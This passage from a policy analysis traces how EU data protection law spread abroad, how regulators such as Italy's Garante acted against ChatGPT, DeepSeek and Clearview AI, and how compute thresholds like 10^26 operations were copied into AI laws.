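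A powerful country such as the United States has considerable room to resist. It has no comprehensive national privacy law, but the Commission approved arrangements for American companies that promised to follow certain principles. The Court of Justice struck down the first arrangement in 2015 and the second in 2020, and a third has applied since 2023. About 4,500 companies had signed up to the first by 2015, so the negotiations still spread some European practices.

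*Digital Trade, Data Protection and the EU Adequacy Club* (Ferracane, Hoekman and colleagues, 2025) estimates that adequacy decisions increase digital trade with the EU. The agreements with the United States account for an important part of this result, so a smaller country that copies the GDPR cannot count on the same gain.

European ideas about data protection also spread through the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that is separate from the EU and has more members. Its 1981 data protection treaty, Convention 108, is open to countries outside Europe. According to Siegmann and Anderljung, a 2018 study found the treaty's ten core elements in all 126 national laws it counted. The treaty also influenced the EU's 1995 directive, so some scholars give the treaty much of the credit for the spread of European ideas. The treaty and EU law reinforce each other's influence, because the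 Commission considers whether a country has joined the treaty when it assesses adequacy.

To isolate the directive's influence, Greenleaf checked 33 non-European laws in 2012 for ten elements of the directive that were missing from earlier international texts. He found at least seven of these elements in 19 of the laws, and at least nine in 13. This is evidence that the laws were not written entirely independently of the directive, since lawmakers who had read only the older texts would have been less likely to include so many of the same elements.

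### How similar the texts are

Governments can also imitate a foreign law simply because it offers a ready-made draft. McNicholas and Crum (2024), in *The Political Economy of Data Protection Laws*, measured how much wording 148 data protection laws share. One of their measures, Jaccard distance, is

1 − (phrases in both laws) / (phrases in either law)

The distance ranges from 0 for identical laws to 1 for laws with no phrases in common. If two laws have 100 distinct phrases each and share 40, they have 160 distinct phrases in total, so the distance is 1 − 40/160 = 0.75.

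The average for data protection laws was 0.752. McNicholas and Crum provide several comparisons:

| Texts | Jaccard distance |
|---|---|
| India's Companies Act of 1956 and Britain's of 1948, a known copy | 0.541 |
| Singapore's 2001 corporate governance code and Britain's of 2000 | 0.632 |
| Average pair of data protection laws | 0.752 |
| The first US copyright act (1790) and Britain's Statute of Anne (1710) | 0.768 |
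| American and German tax rules with no known connection | 0.926 |

The average pair of data protection laws is therefore about as similar as the first American copyright act and the British statute that influenced it. Some of this similarity exists because any law on personal data has to use certain terms. But about 14% of the pairs scored below 0.69, which is hard to explain by shared vocabulary alone.

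The texts have become more similar over time, and near-copies are more common than ever, but McNicholas and Crum found that laws cluster by region more than they converge on the EU's text. A government may take its draft from a neighbour that had adapted a European one. *The EU's Digital Footprint*, a study of Japan and Singapore, notes that research has also linked closeness to the EU with adopting its rules. Countries that want to join the EU have to adopt its law anyway. Albania, one such country, passed a law in December 2024 that explicitly follows the GDPR.

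McNicholas and Crum also distinguish learning, in which lawmakers wait to see how a foreign law works, from imitation, in which they copy it without waiting. They conclude that imitation drives many adoptions. The four most similar pairs of laws were on average only 3.5 years apart, compared with more than eight years for gambling agreements between American states and tribes. The GDPR did not apply until two years after its adoption, so 3.5 years leaves little time to observe results. Copying without waiting for results produces an information cascade. However, the short gap does not rule out learning, because lawmakers could have drawn on decades of experience with older European laws.

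### Brazil's version of the GDPR

Brazil's government opened a consultation on a data protection bill in 2010, before the Commission had proposed the GDPR. The president signed the General Data Protection Law (LGPD) in August 2018, less than three months after the GDPR took effect. In *Protection of Personal Data*, a comparison of the twelve largest economies, Angelillo finds that the GDPR demonstrably influenced the LGPD.

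The LGPD has the same basic design. It defines personal data broadly, requires a legal ground for each use and gives people rights to see, correct, move and delete their data. It also restricts transfers abroad and provides for adequacy decisions of Brazil's own. The details differ more:

| | GDPR | LGPD |
|---|---|---|
| Legal grounds for using data | Six | Ten, including the protection of credit |
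| Usual deadline for giving people their data | One month | 15 days |
| Decisions made only by a computer | A right to human intervention in many cases | A right to a review, which may itself be automated |
| Maximum fine | €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | 2% of revenue in Brazil, up to 50 million reais (about €8 million) per violation |

The rule on automated decisions matters most for AI. Brazil's law of August 2018 provided for human review of these decisions, but the government removed that requirement in December. Congress tried to restore it in 2019, and President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the change, partly because he thought it would burden start-ups. Lenders and employers that use AI therefore face a weaker rule in Brazil than in Europe, although both laws address the same problem.

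The fines differ even more. A company with worldwide revenue of €10 billion risks up to €400 million under the GDPR, about 50 times the Brazilian maximum for a single violation. Brazil's regulator did not issue its first fine until July 2023, almost three years after the law took effect. It fined a small telemarketing company 14,400 reais, or about $3,000. Two months earlier, Ireland's regulator had fined Meta €1.2 billion under the GDPR.

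In January 2026, more than seven years after Brazil passed its data protection law, the European Commission recognised the country's protection as adequate, and Brazil recognised the EU's in return. The prospect of an adequacy decision may have encouraged Brazilian lawmakers, but the bill, which began in 2010, also had domestic causes.

### Common causes and weak copies

*From Brussels Effect to Gravity Assists* (2023) summarises five explanations that the political scientist Colin Bennett offered in 1992 for why countries' privacy laws converge. Countries may face the same technical problems, copy each other, share a network of experts, follow an international organisation or yield to pressure from another country. If the first explanation is right, many places would have passed privacy laws without the EU. The other four involve influence, which could come from outside the EU.

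Most countries probably had more than one reason for adopting laws inspired by the GDPR. The think tank CEPA, which maps these laws, says governments adopted them partly because they share Europe's concerns and partly to keep data flowing. Common causes can explain why countries passed privacy laws, and why so many did so as internet use grew, but they are much worse at explaining why two laws contain the same phrases or the same list of legal grounds.

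The source of a rule can also be hard to identify. California passed a privacy law in 2018 that resembles the GDPR in several ways, and other American states then considered similar bills. *Catalyzing Privacy Law* (Chander, Kaminski and McGeveran, 2019) questions the common view that the GDPR drove these bills and points to California instead. If this is right, counting every state privacy law as a copy of the GDPR overstates the EU's influence.

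Laws copied from the GDPR may also leave out what made it effective. According to McNicholas and Crum, Zimbabwe's law accepts implied consent as a legal ground for using personal data, which the GDPR does not. Zimbabwe also omits the duty to assess high-risk uses in advance. China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 gives people GDPR-like rights against companies, but Siegmann and Anderljung note that it does not curb state surveillance. Someone comparing only the legal texts would miss much of this difference.

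Other critics think countries copy the EU's rules too closely. ITIF, an American think tank that supports lighter technology regulation, argues in *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) that EU rules spread through pressure over market access, without democratic participation by the people affected or regard for local conditions. This objection has some force where a small regulator must apply rules written for a rich continent. But Brazil debated its bill for eight years and changed many details, so copying does not always bypass local politics.

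### The EU revises its own law

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital rules. One change would have narrowed the definition of personal data, on which the rest of the law depends. Information would not necessarily count as personal for one organisation just because another could use it to identify someone.

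The Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate laws, agreed its position on 21 October 2026, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the governments kept the existing definition. They did support changes that would make it easier to train AI models on personal data, including sensitive data, subject to safeguards. The privacy group noyb attacked this as "digital expropriation" in *AI*.

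The changes are not yet law. The Parliament must agree on a position before it can negotiate with the Council, and a split in its largest party group had halted work there by early December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus* by Svenskt Näringsliv, Sweden's main business federation.

Other countries therefore have no final text to copy. Even if the EU had adopted the changes in 2025, it would be early to expect imitators, because the most similar pairs of laws were 3.5 years apart. Many countries are still building on the older model. IAPP's *Notes on the updated Global Privacy Law and DPA Directory* lists new regulators in Ecuador and Indonesia and new rules that bring India's privacy law into force.

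We may soon learn more about the EU's influence from amendments than from new laws. Greenleaf's survey *Global data privacy laws 2025* concludes for the first time that revisions of existing laws now matter more than first laws in new countries. Britain kept the GDPR as domestic law when it left the EU. In June 2025, five months before the Commission's proposal, it loosened some of the rules, including those on automated decisions. The Commission still renewed Britain's adequacy decision that December. A country that copied EU law can evidently depart from it in some respects without losing access to European data.

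### Whether the AI Act meets Bradford's conditions

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, three years after the Commission proposed it. The Act bans a few uses of AI and sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties. The original proposal did not include these duties, and negotiators wrote most of them after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Parts of the Act are newer and less tested than anything in the GDPR was when it was adopted.

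Siegmann and Anderljung made their forecast in August 2022, when the Act was still a proposal. They expected companies to apply some of its rules worldwide and other governments to copy parts of it. Bradford's conditions suggest where this is most likely:

- **Market size.** They put the EU's share of the global AI market at 15% or more. Multinational companies dominate that market, but many high-risk uses are in government services, which differ from country to country.
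- **Strictness and expertise.** They judged the EU more likely to pass strict rules than the United States. China had already gone further in some areas, such as algorithms that recommend online content.
- **Ability to leave.** European consumers stay put, but a company can withhold a product from them. Meta, for example, did not license the Llama 3.2 models that process images to people and companies based in the EU.
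- **Cost of separate versions.** This depends on how early in development the versions must diverge. A rule that affects how a company trains a model is expensive to follow in only one region, whereas a label on a chatbot is easy to remove elsewhere.

They therefore thought worldwide compliance was likely for medical devices and some general-purpose models, plausible for software that manages workers, and unlikely for most government uses and banned practices. They thought the most important influence might be on other governments, if the duties for high-risk systems became the accepted standard for responsible AI.

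Unlike the GDPR, the AI Act has no adequacy decisions, so a country gains no special access to the EU market by copying it. This weakens the comparison between the two laws. To sell a high-risk system in the EU, a foreign company must meet the Act's requirements regardless of its home country's law.

### What other countries have adopted

Later laws fit this more cautious view. The table compares three of them with the AI Act.

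| Country | Status | Similar to the AI Act | Different |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | In force since January 2026 | Extra duties for "high-impact" systems, labels on AI-generated content, local representatives for large foreign companies | No list of banned uses; fines of at most 30 million won (about $20,000) |
| Japan | Fully in force since September 2025 | General support for transparency and safety | Mainly promotes AI; no fines |
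| Brazil | Bill passed by the Senate in December 2024 and sent to the lower house | Banned uses and duties for high-risk systems | Payment for copyrighted works used in training |

Of the laws enacted, South Korea's is the closest to the EU's AI Act, but its maximum fine is tiny compared with the Act's €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue. Its duties for high-impact systems took effect before the EU's duties for high-risk ones, so South Korea could not have seen how the European rules worked in practice. In McNicholas and Crum's terms, this is imitation rather than learning.

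Brazil's AI bill borrows from the country's own data protection law as well as from Europe, and its maximum fine of 2% of revenue, up to 50 million reais, matches the one in that law. Vietnam passed a law in December 2025 that also sorts AI systems by risk. Japan is the clearest contrast. It had adapted its data protection rules to win an adequacy decision from the EU, but it chose a much lighter law for AI, where the EU offered no such reward. This one case does not prove that the reward made the difference, especially since Japan's government wanted to encourage AI investment.

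### How firmly the two laws have locked in

The GDPR and the 1995 directive easily meet the first part of the test for lock-in, since many governments adopted their rules and wording and some companies changed their conduct. They partly meet the second part, because many countries would probably have passed privacy laws without the EU, but the directive's distinctive elements would have been less common. Being first mattered less than having a large market and a reward to offer, since Sweden passed the first law and had neither.

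The third part is whether leaving a rule now costs more than rejecting it at the start would have. Suppose 100 companies in a small country receive data from the EU when the country first considers seeking an adequacy decision, and each would pay €20,000 a year for contracts and legal advice without one. Rejecting EU-style rules would cost these companies €2 million a year. If the country gets the decision and 1,000 companies come to depend on it, losing it would cost them €20 million a year.

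Ferracane and colleagues found that countries with EU adequacy decisions also trade more digital services with each other, so losing that status may do more harm as the group grows. But a country loses it only by departing far enough from EU standards, and Britain's experience suggests that smaller changes are safe. Countries therefore find it harder to abandon the GDPR's general design than to change its details. If the EU relaxed its own rules, it could let all these countries relax theirs without losing access to European data.

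The AI Act has so far met only the first part of the test, and only in a few countries. Later laws share its emphasis on risk, but regulators have long applied stricter rules to more dangerous products, so the AI Act and the later laws may both have drawn on that practice. South Korea could also repeal its AI law without losing any access to the EU market, because its exporters have to comply with the AI Act either way.

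## The first orders by data protection regulators against AI companies

The GDPR took years to write, but a national regulator can apply it to a new product within days. On 20 March 2023 a software bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and may have exposed some subscribers' names, email addresses and partial card numbers. Ten days later Italy's data protection regulator, Garante Privacy, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked Italian users in response. Italy was the first European country to block the chatbot, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Italian watchdog puts short-term block on ChatGPT* (2023).

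### Four weeks without ChatGPT

Liguori and Foco (2023) list the grounds for the order in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*:

- OpenAI did not properly inform users, or other people whose data it had collected, about what it did with the data.
- It had no proper legal ground for collecting personal data to train its models.
- ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people, although the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate.
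- OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its terms excluded children under 13.

The bug potentially affected only 440 Italian users, but these objections concerned the way OpenAI had built and run the whole service.

The Garante's president issued the order alone. It would have lapsed unless the four-member board confirmed it within a month, as Il Foglio (2023) reported, and the board did so on 8 April. The regulator had investigated little by then. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) records that it sent OpenAI questions about how ChatGPT worked on 4 April, five days after the order, and that OpenAI answered them on 19 May. This sequence is normal because provisional orders exist to prevent harm during an investigation, but it meant that a foreign regulator could learn little from the order about how language models handle personal data.

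After a video meeting and two letters from OpenAI, the regulator offered to suspend the order if OpenAI met nine conditions, set out in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). The table lists the main ones.

| The regulator's condition | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| Explain how it uses personal data for training | Published a new privacy notice |
| Let people object to this use | Offered an online form to people in Europe |
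| Let people correct false information about them, or delete it if correction is impossible | Accepted requests, but was still researching how to make corrections |
| Stop citing its contract with users as the legal ground for training on their data | Switched to "legitimate interest" |
| Ask users their age | Asked new users for a date of birth and existing users to confirm their age |
| Adopt stronger age checks by 30 September | Chose an outside company, Yoti, to run them |
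| Run a publicity campaign agreed with the regulator | Gave a newspaper interview and bought advertisements without the regulator's agreement |

Legitimate interest is a legal ground that lets an organisation use personal data without consent, provided that people's rights do not outweigh its reasons.

ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, 29 days after the order. The inquiry continued as part of a European task force, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy, but OpenAI still under review* (2023). The block had been easy to get round. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) found a sudden jump in Italian searches for VPN services and use of the Tor network, both of which can disguise a user's location.

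### The fine and its annulment

In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, about 1.58% of its 2023 revenue. Of this, €9 million was for failings over age checks, transparency and the legal ground for training, €5.68 million for the inadequate publicity campaign, and €320,000 for not reporting the bug to the Garante.

The fine left the hardest questions open. The Garante found that OpenAI could not prove it had chosen a legal ground for training before it started, but this does not settle whether legitimate interest can justify the training. The Garante sent the complaint about false information to Ireland's Data Protection Commission because it considered that breach to be continuing and OpenAI's Irish subsidiary had been officially recognized as its EU base on 15 February 2024.

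The transfer followed from the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule. A company with its main base in an EU country normally has that country's regulator as its one lead regulator for activities that affect several countries. The Garante believed it could still punish breaches that had ended before February 2024.

A court in Rome disagreed and annulled the whole fine on 18 March 2026, without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. The judgment, Tribunale di Roma (2026), relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, the body in which national regulators coordinate. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead regulator if a company sets up an EU base before the final decision. The Garante replied that the opinion covered only continuing breaches. But the Board had written that the question "mainly" concerned these, and the judge inferred that it could also concern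 completed ones. She also noted that other regulators had sent their files on OpenAI to Ireland.

The Board's 2019 opinion was not binding and predated ChatGPT, but its answer to a procedural question decided whether Europe's first fine over the launch of a generative AI product would stand.

*Establish, Then Escape?*, a critique of the judgment, argues that the ruling may leave nobody able to punish the breaches. By its account, Ireland's authority comes from OpenAI's Irish base, which did not exist when the company launched ChatGPT. In its hypothetical example, DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company with no EU base, opens one a month before a regulator fines it, and every pending case against it collapses. The objection is serious, but the judge's rule has the advantage of a clear date. Under the Garante's approach, a court would have to decide what kind of breach had occurred before it knew which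 regulator could act.

Under the judgment, any regulator can still take urgent provisional measures to protect people in its own country, but the GDPR limits these to three months when another regulator is in the lead. If higher courts agree with the Rome court, a regulator outside Ireland could still block an Irish-based company's chatbot within days but could not finish a careful investigation of the company. That would favour urgent orders, which are the decisions most likely to contain mistakes.

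### What other regulators did

Other regulators' response to Italy's order does not fit an information cascade. The order drew their attention to ChatGPT, but no other European regulator blocked ChatGPT. Spain, Poland and several German states opened investigations, and France received at least five complaints. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that none of these regulators had published a final decision about the launch period by March 2026. The Board set up its task force in April 2023, but the task force's May 2024 report gave only preliminary views.

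Two Asian regulators chose milder remedies. In June 2023, Japan's regulator warned OpenAI not to collect sensitive data without permission. South Korea's regulator fined the company 3.6 million won, about $3,000, over the March bug.

Ireland's regulator relied on negotiation and the courts. In June 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause plans to train AI models on Europeans' public posts. Meta resumed in May 2025 with clearer notices, an easier way to object and technical safeguards. In August 2024 the regulator asked the Irish High Court to stop X from using Europeans' posts to train the chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently. Brazil's regulator acted more like Italy's. It ordered Meta to stop similar training in July 2024 and lifted the order about two months later, after Meta accepted conditions. However, its order came less than three weeks after Meta's pause in Europe, which was a closer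 example for it to follow than Italy's.

The Italian regulator's position on the legal grounds for training AI has outlasted its block on ChatGPT. The regulator, the Garante, ruled out contract and let OpenAI choose between consent and legitimate interest. Meta later relied on legitimate interest too, and the European Data Protection Board accepted in 2024 that it can be a valid ground. But the Board had already rejected contract as a ground for Meta's targeted advertising in December 2022, so regulators shared a reason to distrust contract as a ground before any of them ruled on ChatGPT.

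### Replika and DeepSeek

Before its order against ChatGPT, the Garante had blocked Replika, a companion chatbot app, in February 2023, according to The Verge's *Italian regulators order ChatGPT ban over alleged violation of data privacy laws*. Both orders cited the handling of personal data and the protection of children.

| Service | Urgent order | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Replika | 2 February 2023 | Fine of €5 million in 2025 |
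| ChatGPT | 30 March 2023 | Service resumed after 29 days; a court annulled the later fine |
| DeepSeek | 30 January 2025 | Block still in place in March 2026 |

The Garante questioned DeepSeek two days before acting against it. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, which left the regulator with nothing to negotiate. OpenAI, by contrast, had negotiated with the Garante and returned to Italy within a month.

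These cases form a pattern at one regulator, Italy's Garante, which has also used fines and warnings. Multiplayer.it's *Il Garante della Privacy multa Character.AI per violazioni nella protezione dei dati* reports that it fined the chatbot company Character.AI €158,000. Garante Privacy (2026) describes a formal warning to people who use Grok, ChatGPT or the image tool Clothoff to make deepfakes.

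A pattern is less evident abroad. South Korea suspended new downloads of DeepSeek's app in February 2025 but allowed them again in April, after the company made changes. *Establish, Then Escape?* reports that about a dozen European regulators were investigating DeepSeek separately. They may have been responding to Italy, but the app's sudden popularity and its transfers of data to China gave them independent reasons to investigate.

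### Whether a model contains personal data

The Italian orders dealt with the data companies collect and the answers their chatbots give. A harder question is whether the trained model is itself personal data. If it is, people may be able to demand that their information be removed from the model, and every company that runs a copy needs a legal basis to do so. Copyright law has a similar dispute over whether a model contains copies of songs or pictures.

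Hamburg's data protection regulator concluded in a July 2024 discussion paper that language models contain no personal data, as Denmark's had in guidance the year before. A language model breaks text into fragments called tokens, many of them shorter than a word, and stores numerical relationships between them. The Hamburg regulator argued that these numbers carry no information about a particular person, even if the model sometimes reproduces a passage from its training data. On this view, people have rights over what users type and what the chatbot answers, but not over the model, and a company may lawfully use a model whose developer broke the law in training it.

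The European Data Protection Board took a different position in Opinion 28/2024, which it adopted that December. Ireland's regulator had requested the opinion after Meta's pause, and the GDPR gives the Board at most 14 weeks to answer such a request. The Board decided that a model trained on personal data may or may not be anonymous, depending on the model. To count as anonymous, it must pass both parts of a test:

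1. The likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model is insignificant.
2. The likelihood that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, intentionally or not, is also insignificant.

When deciding whether a model is anonymous, regulators must consider every method that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to extract personal data from it. Suppose a certain prompt makes a chatbot reveal a woman's home address once in 10,000 answers. A program that sends the prompt 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting the address at least once. Whether the model is anonymous then depends on how likely such an attack is. The attacker would also need a way to recognise the true address among invented ones, which gives the Hamburg view some support.

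The two positions lead to different duties. Under the Board's opinion, a company that adopts another developer's model should check whether it was trained lawfully. Regulators may order a developer to delete an unlawfully trained model, a remedy similar to algorithmic disgorgement in the United States.

Neither document binds courts, but regulators have more reason to follow the Board, because a national regulator that departs from a Board opinion risks a binding decision against it. France's regulator built its July 2025 guidance on the Board's test and advised developers to try extracting data from their own models. In May 2025 an appeals court in Cologne drew on the opinion, although on the question of legitimate interest, when it refused to stop Meta from training on public posts.

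Both sides can cite court rulings in their favour. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that whether data are personal can depend on who holds them and whether that holder can identify anyone. This helps the Hamburg view where extraction is difficult. The Munich rulings on memorised lyrics weaken the technical premise of that view by finding that a model can retain recognisable text despite breaking it into tokens.

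### The decisions against Clearview AI

Regulators agreed much more closely about Clearview AI, an American company that collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet. Police use its software to identify people from a picture.

| Regulator | Decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, federal and provincial | Found the collection unlawful in February 2021; three provinces issued orders that December | A court in British Columbia upheld that province's order in 2024 |
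| Australia | Ordered Clearview to stop and delete its data in November 2021 | The regulator ended its pursuit of the company in 2024 |
| Italy and Greece | Fined it €20 million each in 2022 | Clearview disputed that EU law covered it |
| United Kingdom | Fined it £7.5 million in May 2022 | A tribunal overturned the fine in 2023, and a higher tribunal reversed that ruling in 2025 |
| France | Fined it €20 million in October 2022 | The regulator added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not shown that it complied |
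| Netherlands | Fined it €30.5 million in September 2024 | The regulator considered whether the company's directors were personally liable |

The regulators' agreement is weak evidence that they copied one another. Privacy groups filed coordinated complaints in five European countries in May 2021, so several regulators received the same case under nearly the same law. The British and Australian regulators also investigated jointly.

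The fines did little because Clearview had no European office or assets to seize, and American courts generally do not collect foreign penalties. In a 2022 settlement in Illinois, however, Clearview agreed to stop selling access to its database to most private businesses across the United States, where a court could enforce the promise. OpenAI, unlike Clearview, had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy and wanted to keep them. A regulator's control over something a foreign AI company wants may matter more than how many other regulators agree.

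### Product changes that outlast an order

The first part of the test for lock-in is adoption, and the ChatGPT block meets it only through OpenAI's own conduct. The company kept its opt-out from training and its fuller privacy notices after the block ended. It also offered its objection form to people across Europe, although the Garante had required it only for those in Italy. On 25 April 2023, three days before ChatGPT returned to Italy, OpenAI gave users worldwide a setting to keep their conversations out of training.

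The timing suggests that the order at least sped up several of these changes, but it did not cause all of them. The Cross-Border Data Forum article argues that OpenAI would not have voluntarily made changes such as establishing a European presence. However, OpenAI told the Garante that users could opt out through customer support from the day ChatGPT launched, and through an online form from February 2023. According to the Rome judgment, OpenAI also said it had created its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the order.

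Product changes can outlast an order because the law behind it remains. OpenAI still had to comply with the GDPR after its fine was annulled, and removing the opt-out would have risked a new case in Ireland. The cost of leaving, the third part of the test, is therefore mostly the cost of breaking the GDPR, which applied before the order. If the EU relaxed the law, OpenAI could easily remove a form or a switch. Age checks might stay because of the risk of lawsuits. OpenAI announced a system for estimating users' ages in September 2025, weeks after American parents sued it over their son's suicide.

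Opinion 28/2024 has a better chance of becoming locked in, since the Board can press regulators in every EU country to apply it. It has already met the first part of the lock-in test through the French guidance. It is still fairly easy to abandon, because the Board could issue a new opinion and a court could reject the old one. Abandoning it would become harder if developers designed their training around the Board's test for anonymity, since they cannot easily rebuild a finished model when that test changes.

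## Early numbers, definitions and standards for AI safety

Standards organisations publish numbers, definitions and procedures for others to build on, and each person who uses one gives the next person a reason to choose the same one.

### How one user attracts the next

In 1985 the economic historian Paul David used the QWERTY keyboard to explain this process. Offices bought QWERTY typewriters because typists knew the layout, and typists learned it because offices had the machines. David pointed to three conditions: the machine and the typist's skills had to fit together, costs fell as more people used the layout, and nobody could recover the time they had spent learning it. Liebowitz and Margolis dispute the evidence that a rival layout was faster. If they are right, QWERTY's persistence did no harm.

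AI safety standards meet the same conditions. A developer's paperwork has to fit its customers' contracts and its auditor's checklist. Audits get cheaper as more auditors learn the standard, and a company cannot recover what it spent on certification. Laws that name a standard strengthen the effect.

The first few choices can decide which standard wins, as Arthur showed in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Suppose half of all companies prefer AI safety standard A and half prefer standard B. Each company values its preferred standard at 10 and the other at 6.5. It adds 1 to a standard's value for every company already using that standard, since more users bring more trained auditors and more customers who recognise the certificate. Companies choose one at a time, in random order.

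At first every company picks its favourite, so A's lead over B is equally likely to rise or fall by one with each choice. Once A is four companies ahead, even a company that prefers B chooses A, because 6.5 + 4 is more than 10, and so does every company after it. On average, one standard or the other takes over after 16 companies have chosen.

| A's lead over B | Probability that A takes over |
|---|---|
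| None | 50% |
| 1 company | 62.5% |
| 2 companies | 75% |
| 3 companies | 87.5% |

A government can create an early lead that would otherwise come from luck. If it requires A in three contracts before anyone else has chosen, A starts three companies ahead and will probably take over, although half the companies would prefer B. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Increasing Returns*, the economist Alfred Marshall guessed in 1890 that such a market would go to "whatever firm first gets a good start".

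The example assumes that using A doesn't help with B, but standards bodies publish tables showing which parts of two standards match. If these tables let half the benefit of each new user carry over to the other standard, a lead of one company is worth only 0.5, and a standard needs a lead of eight to take over. Reaching that lead takes 64 companies on average, which leaves much more time to discover that the leading standard is worse.

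### Where 10^26 and 10^25 came from

Laws on the most powerful AI models have to specify which models they cover. Many use a compute threshold, an amount of computation used to train a model, above which legal duties apply. The unit is one operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Engineers estimate the total for a language model from its parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and from the tokens of text it trains on:

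compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so it took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first legal threshold. Developers had to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the order also covered computing clusters that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second. A cluster at that threshold would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days at full speed, or in about a month at a more realistic 40% of full speed.

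EU negotiators agreed on a lower figure that December. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must then assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents.

Neither text explains its number, but the models of the time suggest a reason. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, by outside estimates. The American threshold was five times higher, so it applied only to future models. The European threshold was half GPT-4's total, and the Commission said at the time that it covered GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The choice between the two figures was therefore mostly about whether to regulate existing models, and nobody had measured an amount of computation at which models become dangerous.

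The American figure remained in use after President Donald Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, because Californian legislators had already copied the figure into a bill, SB 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in September 2024, but its narrower successor, SB 53, became law a year later with the same number. New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul presented it as building on California's law.

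The wording of SB 53 is good evidence that its drafters copied the executive order. The National Law Review reports that the bill covers models trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", exactly the words used in the order. Independent drafters might have chosen the same round number, but they are unlikely to have written the same phrase. In July 2025, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) stated that 10^26 "has emerged as a standard for additional scrutiny", six months after the order that introduced it had lapsed.

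The number has become harder to adjust as legislators have copied it:

| Instrument | Threshold | Who can change the number |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10^26 | The Secretary of Commerce |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 | The Commission, unless Parliament or the member states object |
| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | 10^26, and a training cost above $100 million | A state agency, from 2027 |
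| California's SB 53, 2025 | 10^26 | Only the legislature |

Early drafts of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general change the definitions by regulation. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the final version instead requires the state's Department of Technology to send recommendations to the legislature. The first are due by 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

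### Frontier models below the line

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) showed how far AI development had moved away from these numbers. In it, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took considerably less. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish confirmed that these totals include reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, so the totals are not low because that stage was left out.

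This matters most in California, where SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, but not when it releases one trained with 8 × 10^25, even if that model is more capable. Most of these Claude models may still be above the EU's threshold of 10^25, although "considerably less" than 10^26 could in some cases mean less than 10^25 too.

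Lawyers had expected the opposite problem. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warned that growing investment would push more models over the threshold, and the law would cover developers it was never meant for. Both problems are real because two trends have opposite effects. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that training compute for frontier systems doubles about every six months, which is a factor of 64 in three years. At that rate, a leading developer that used 2 × 10^25 operations in 2023 would use more than 10^27 in 2026.

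But better algorithms achieve the same result with less computation. If they cut the computation needed to a third each year, a capability that took 10^26 operations in 2023 would take about 3.7 × 10^24 three years later, below even the European threshold. A fixed threshold can cover more models every year while missing more of the capabilities that worried its drafters. Kaplan's figures suggest that the second trend has been strong at Anthropic. However, they come from one company, and as a reply to backslashN's post points out, the statement does not rule out that its most capable models used more than 10^26 operations.

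### Keeping, updating or replacing the threshold

The main argument for keeping compute thresholds is that the alternatives are harder to apply. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts Newsom convened after his veto, lists three advantages. People know how to measure compute, a developer can estimate it before building the model, and companies that run data centres may be able to verify it. The report also lists three defects. Image and text models use very different amounts of compute, better algorithms quickly make any threshold obsolete, and compute doesn't indicate how many people will use a model. The experts concluded that compute works best as an easy first filter for finding developers who deserve a closer look.

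Verification is weaker in practice than the written rules suggest. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that regulators rely on the figures developers report and have no independent way to check them. Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute have usually been too high, so outsiders could not have learned from them that the models were below the threshold.

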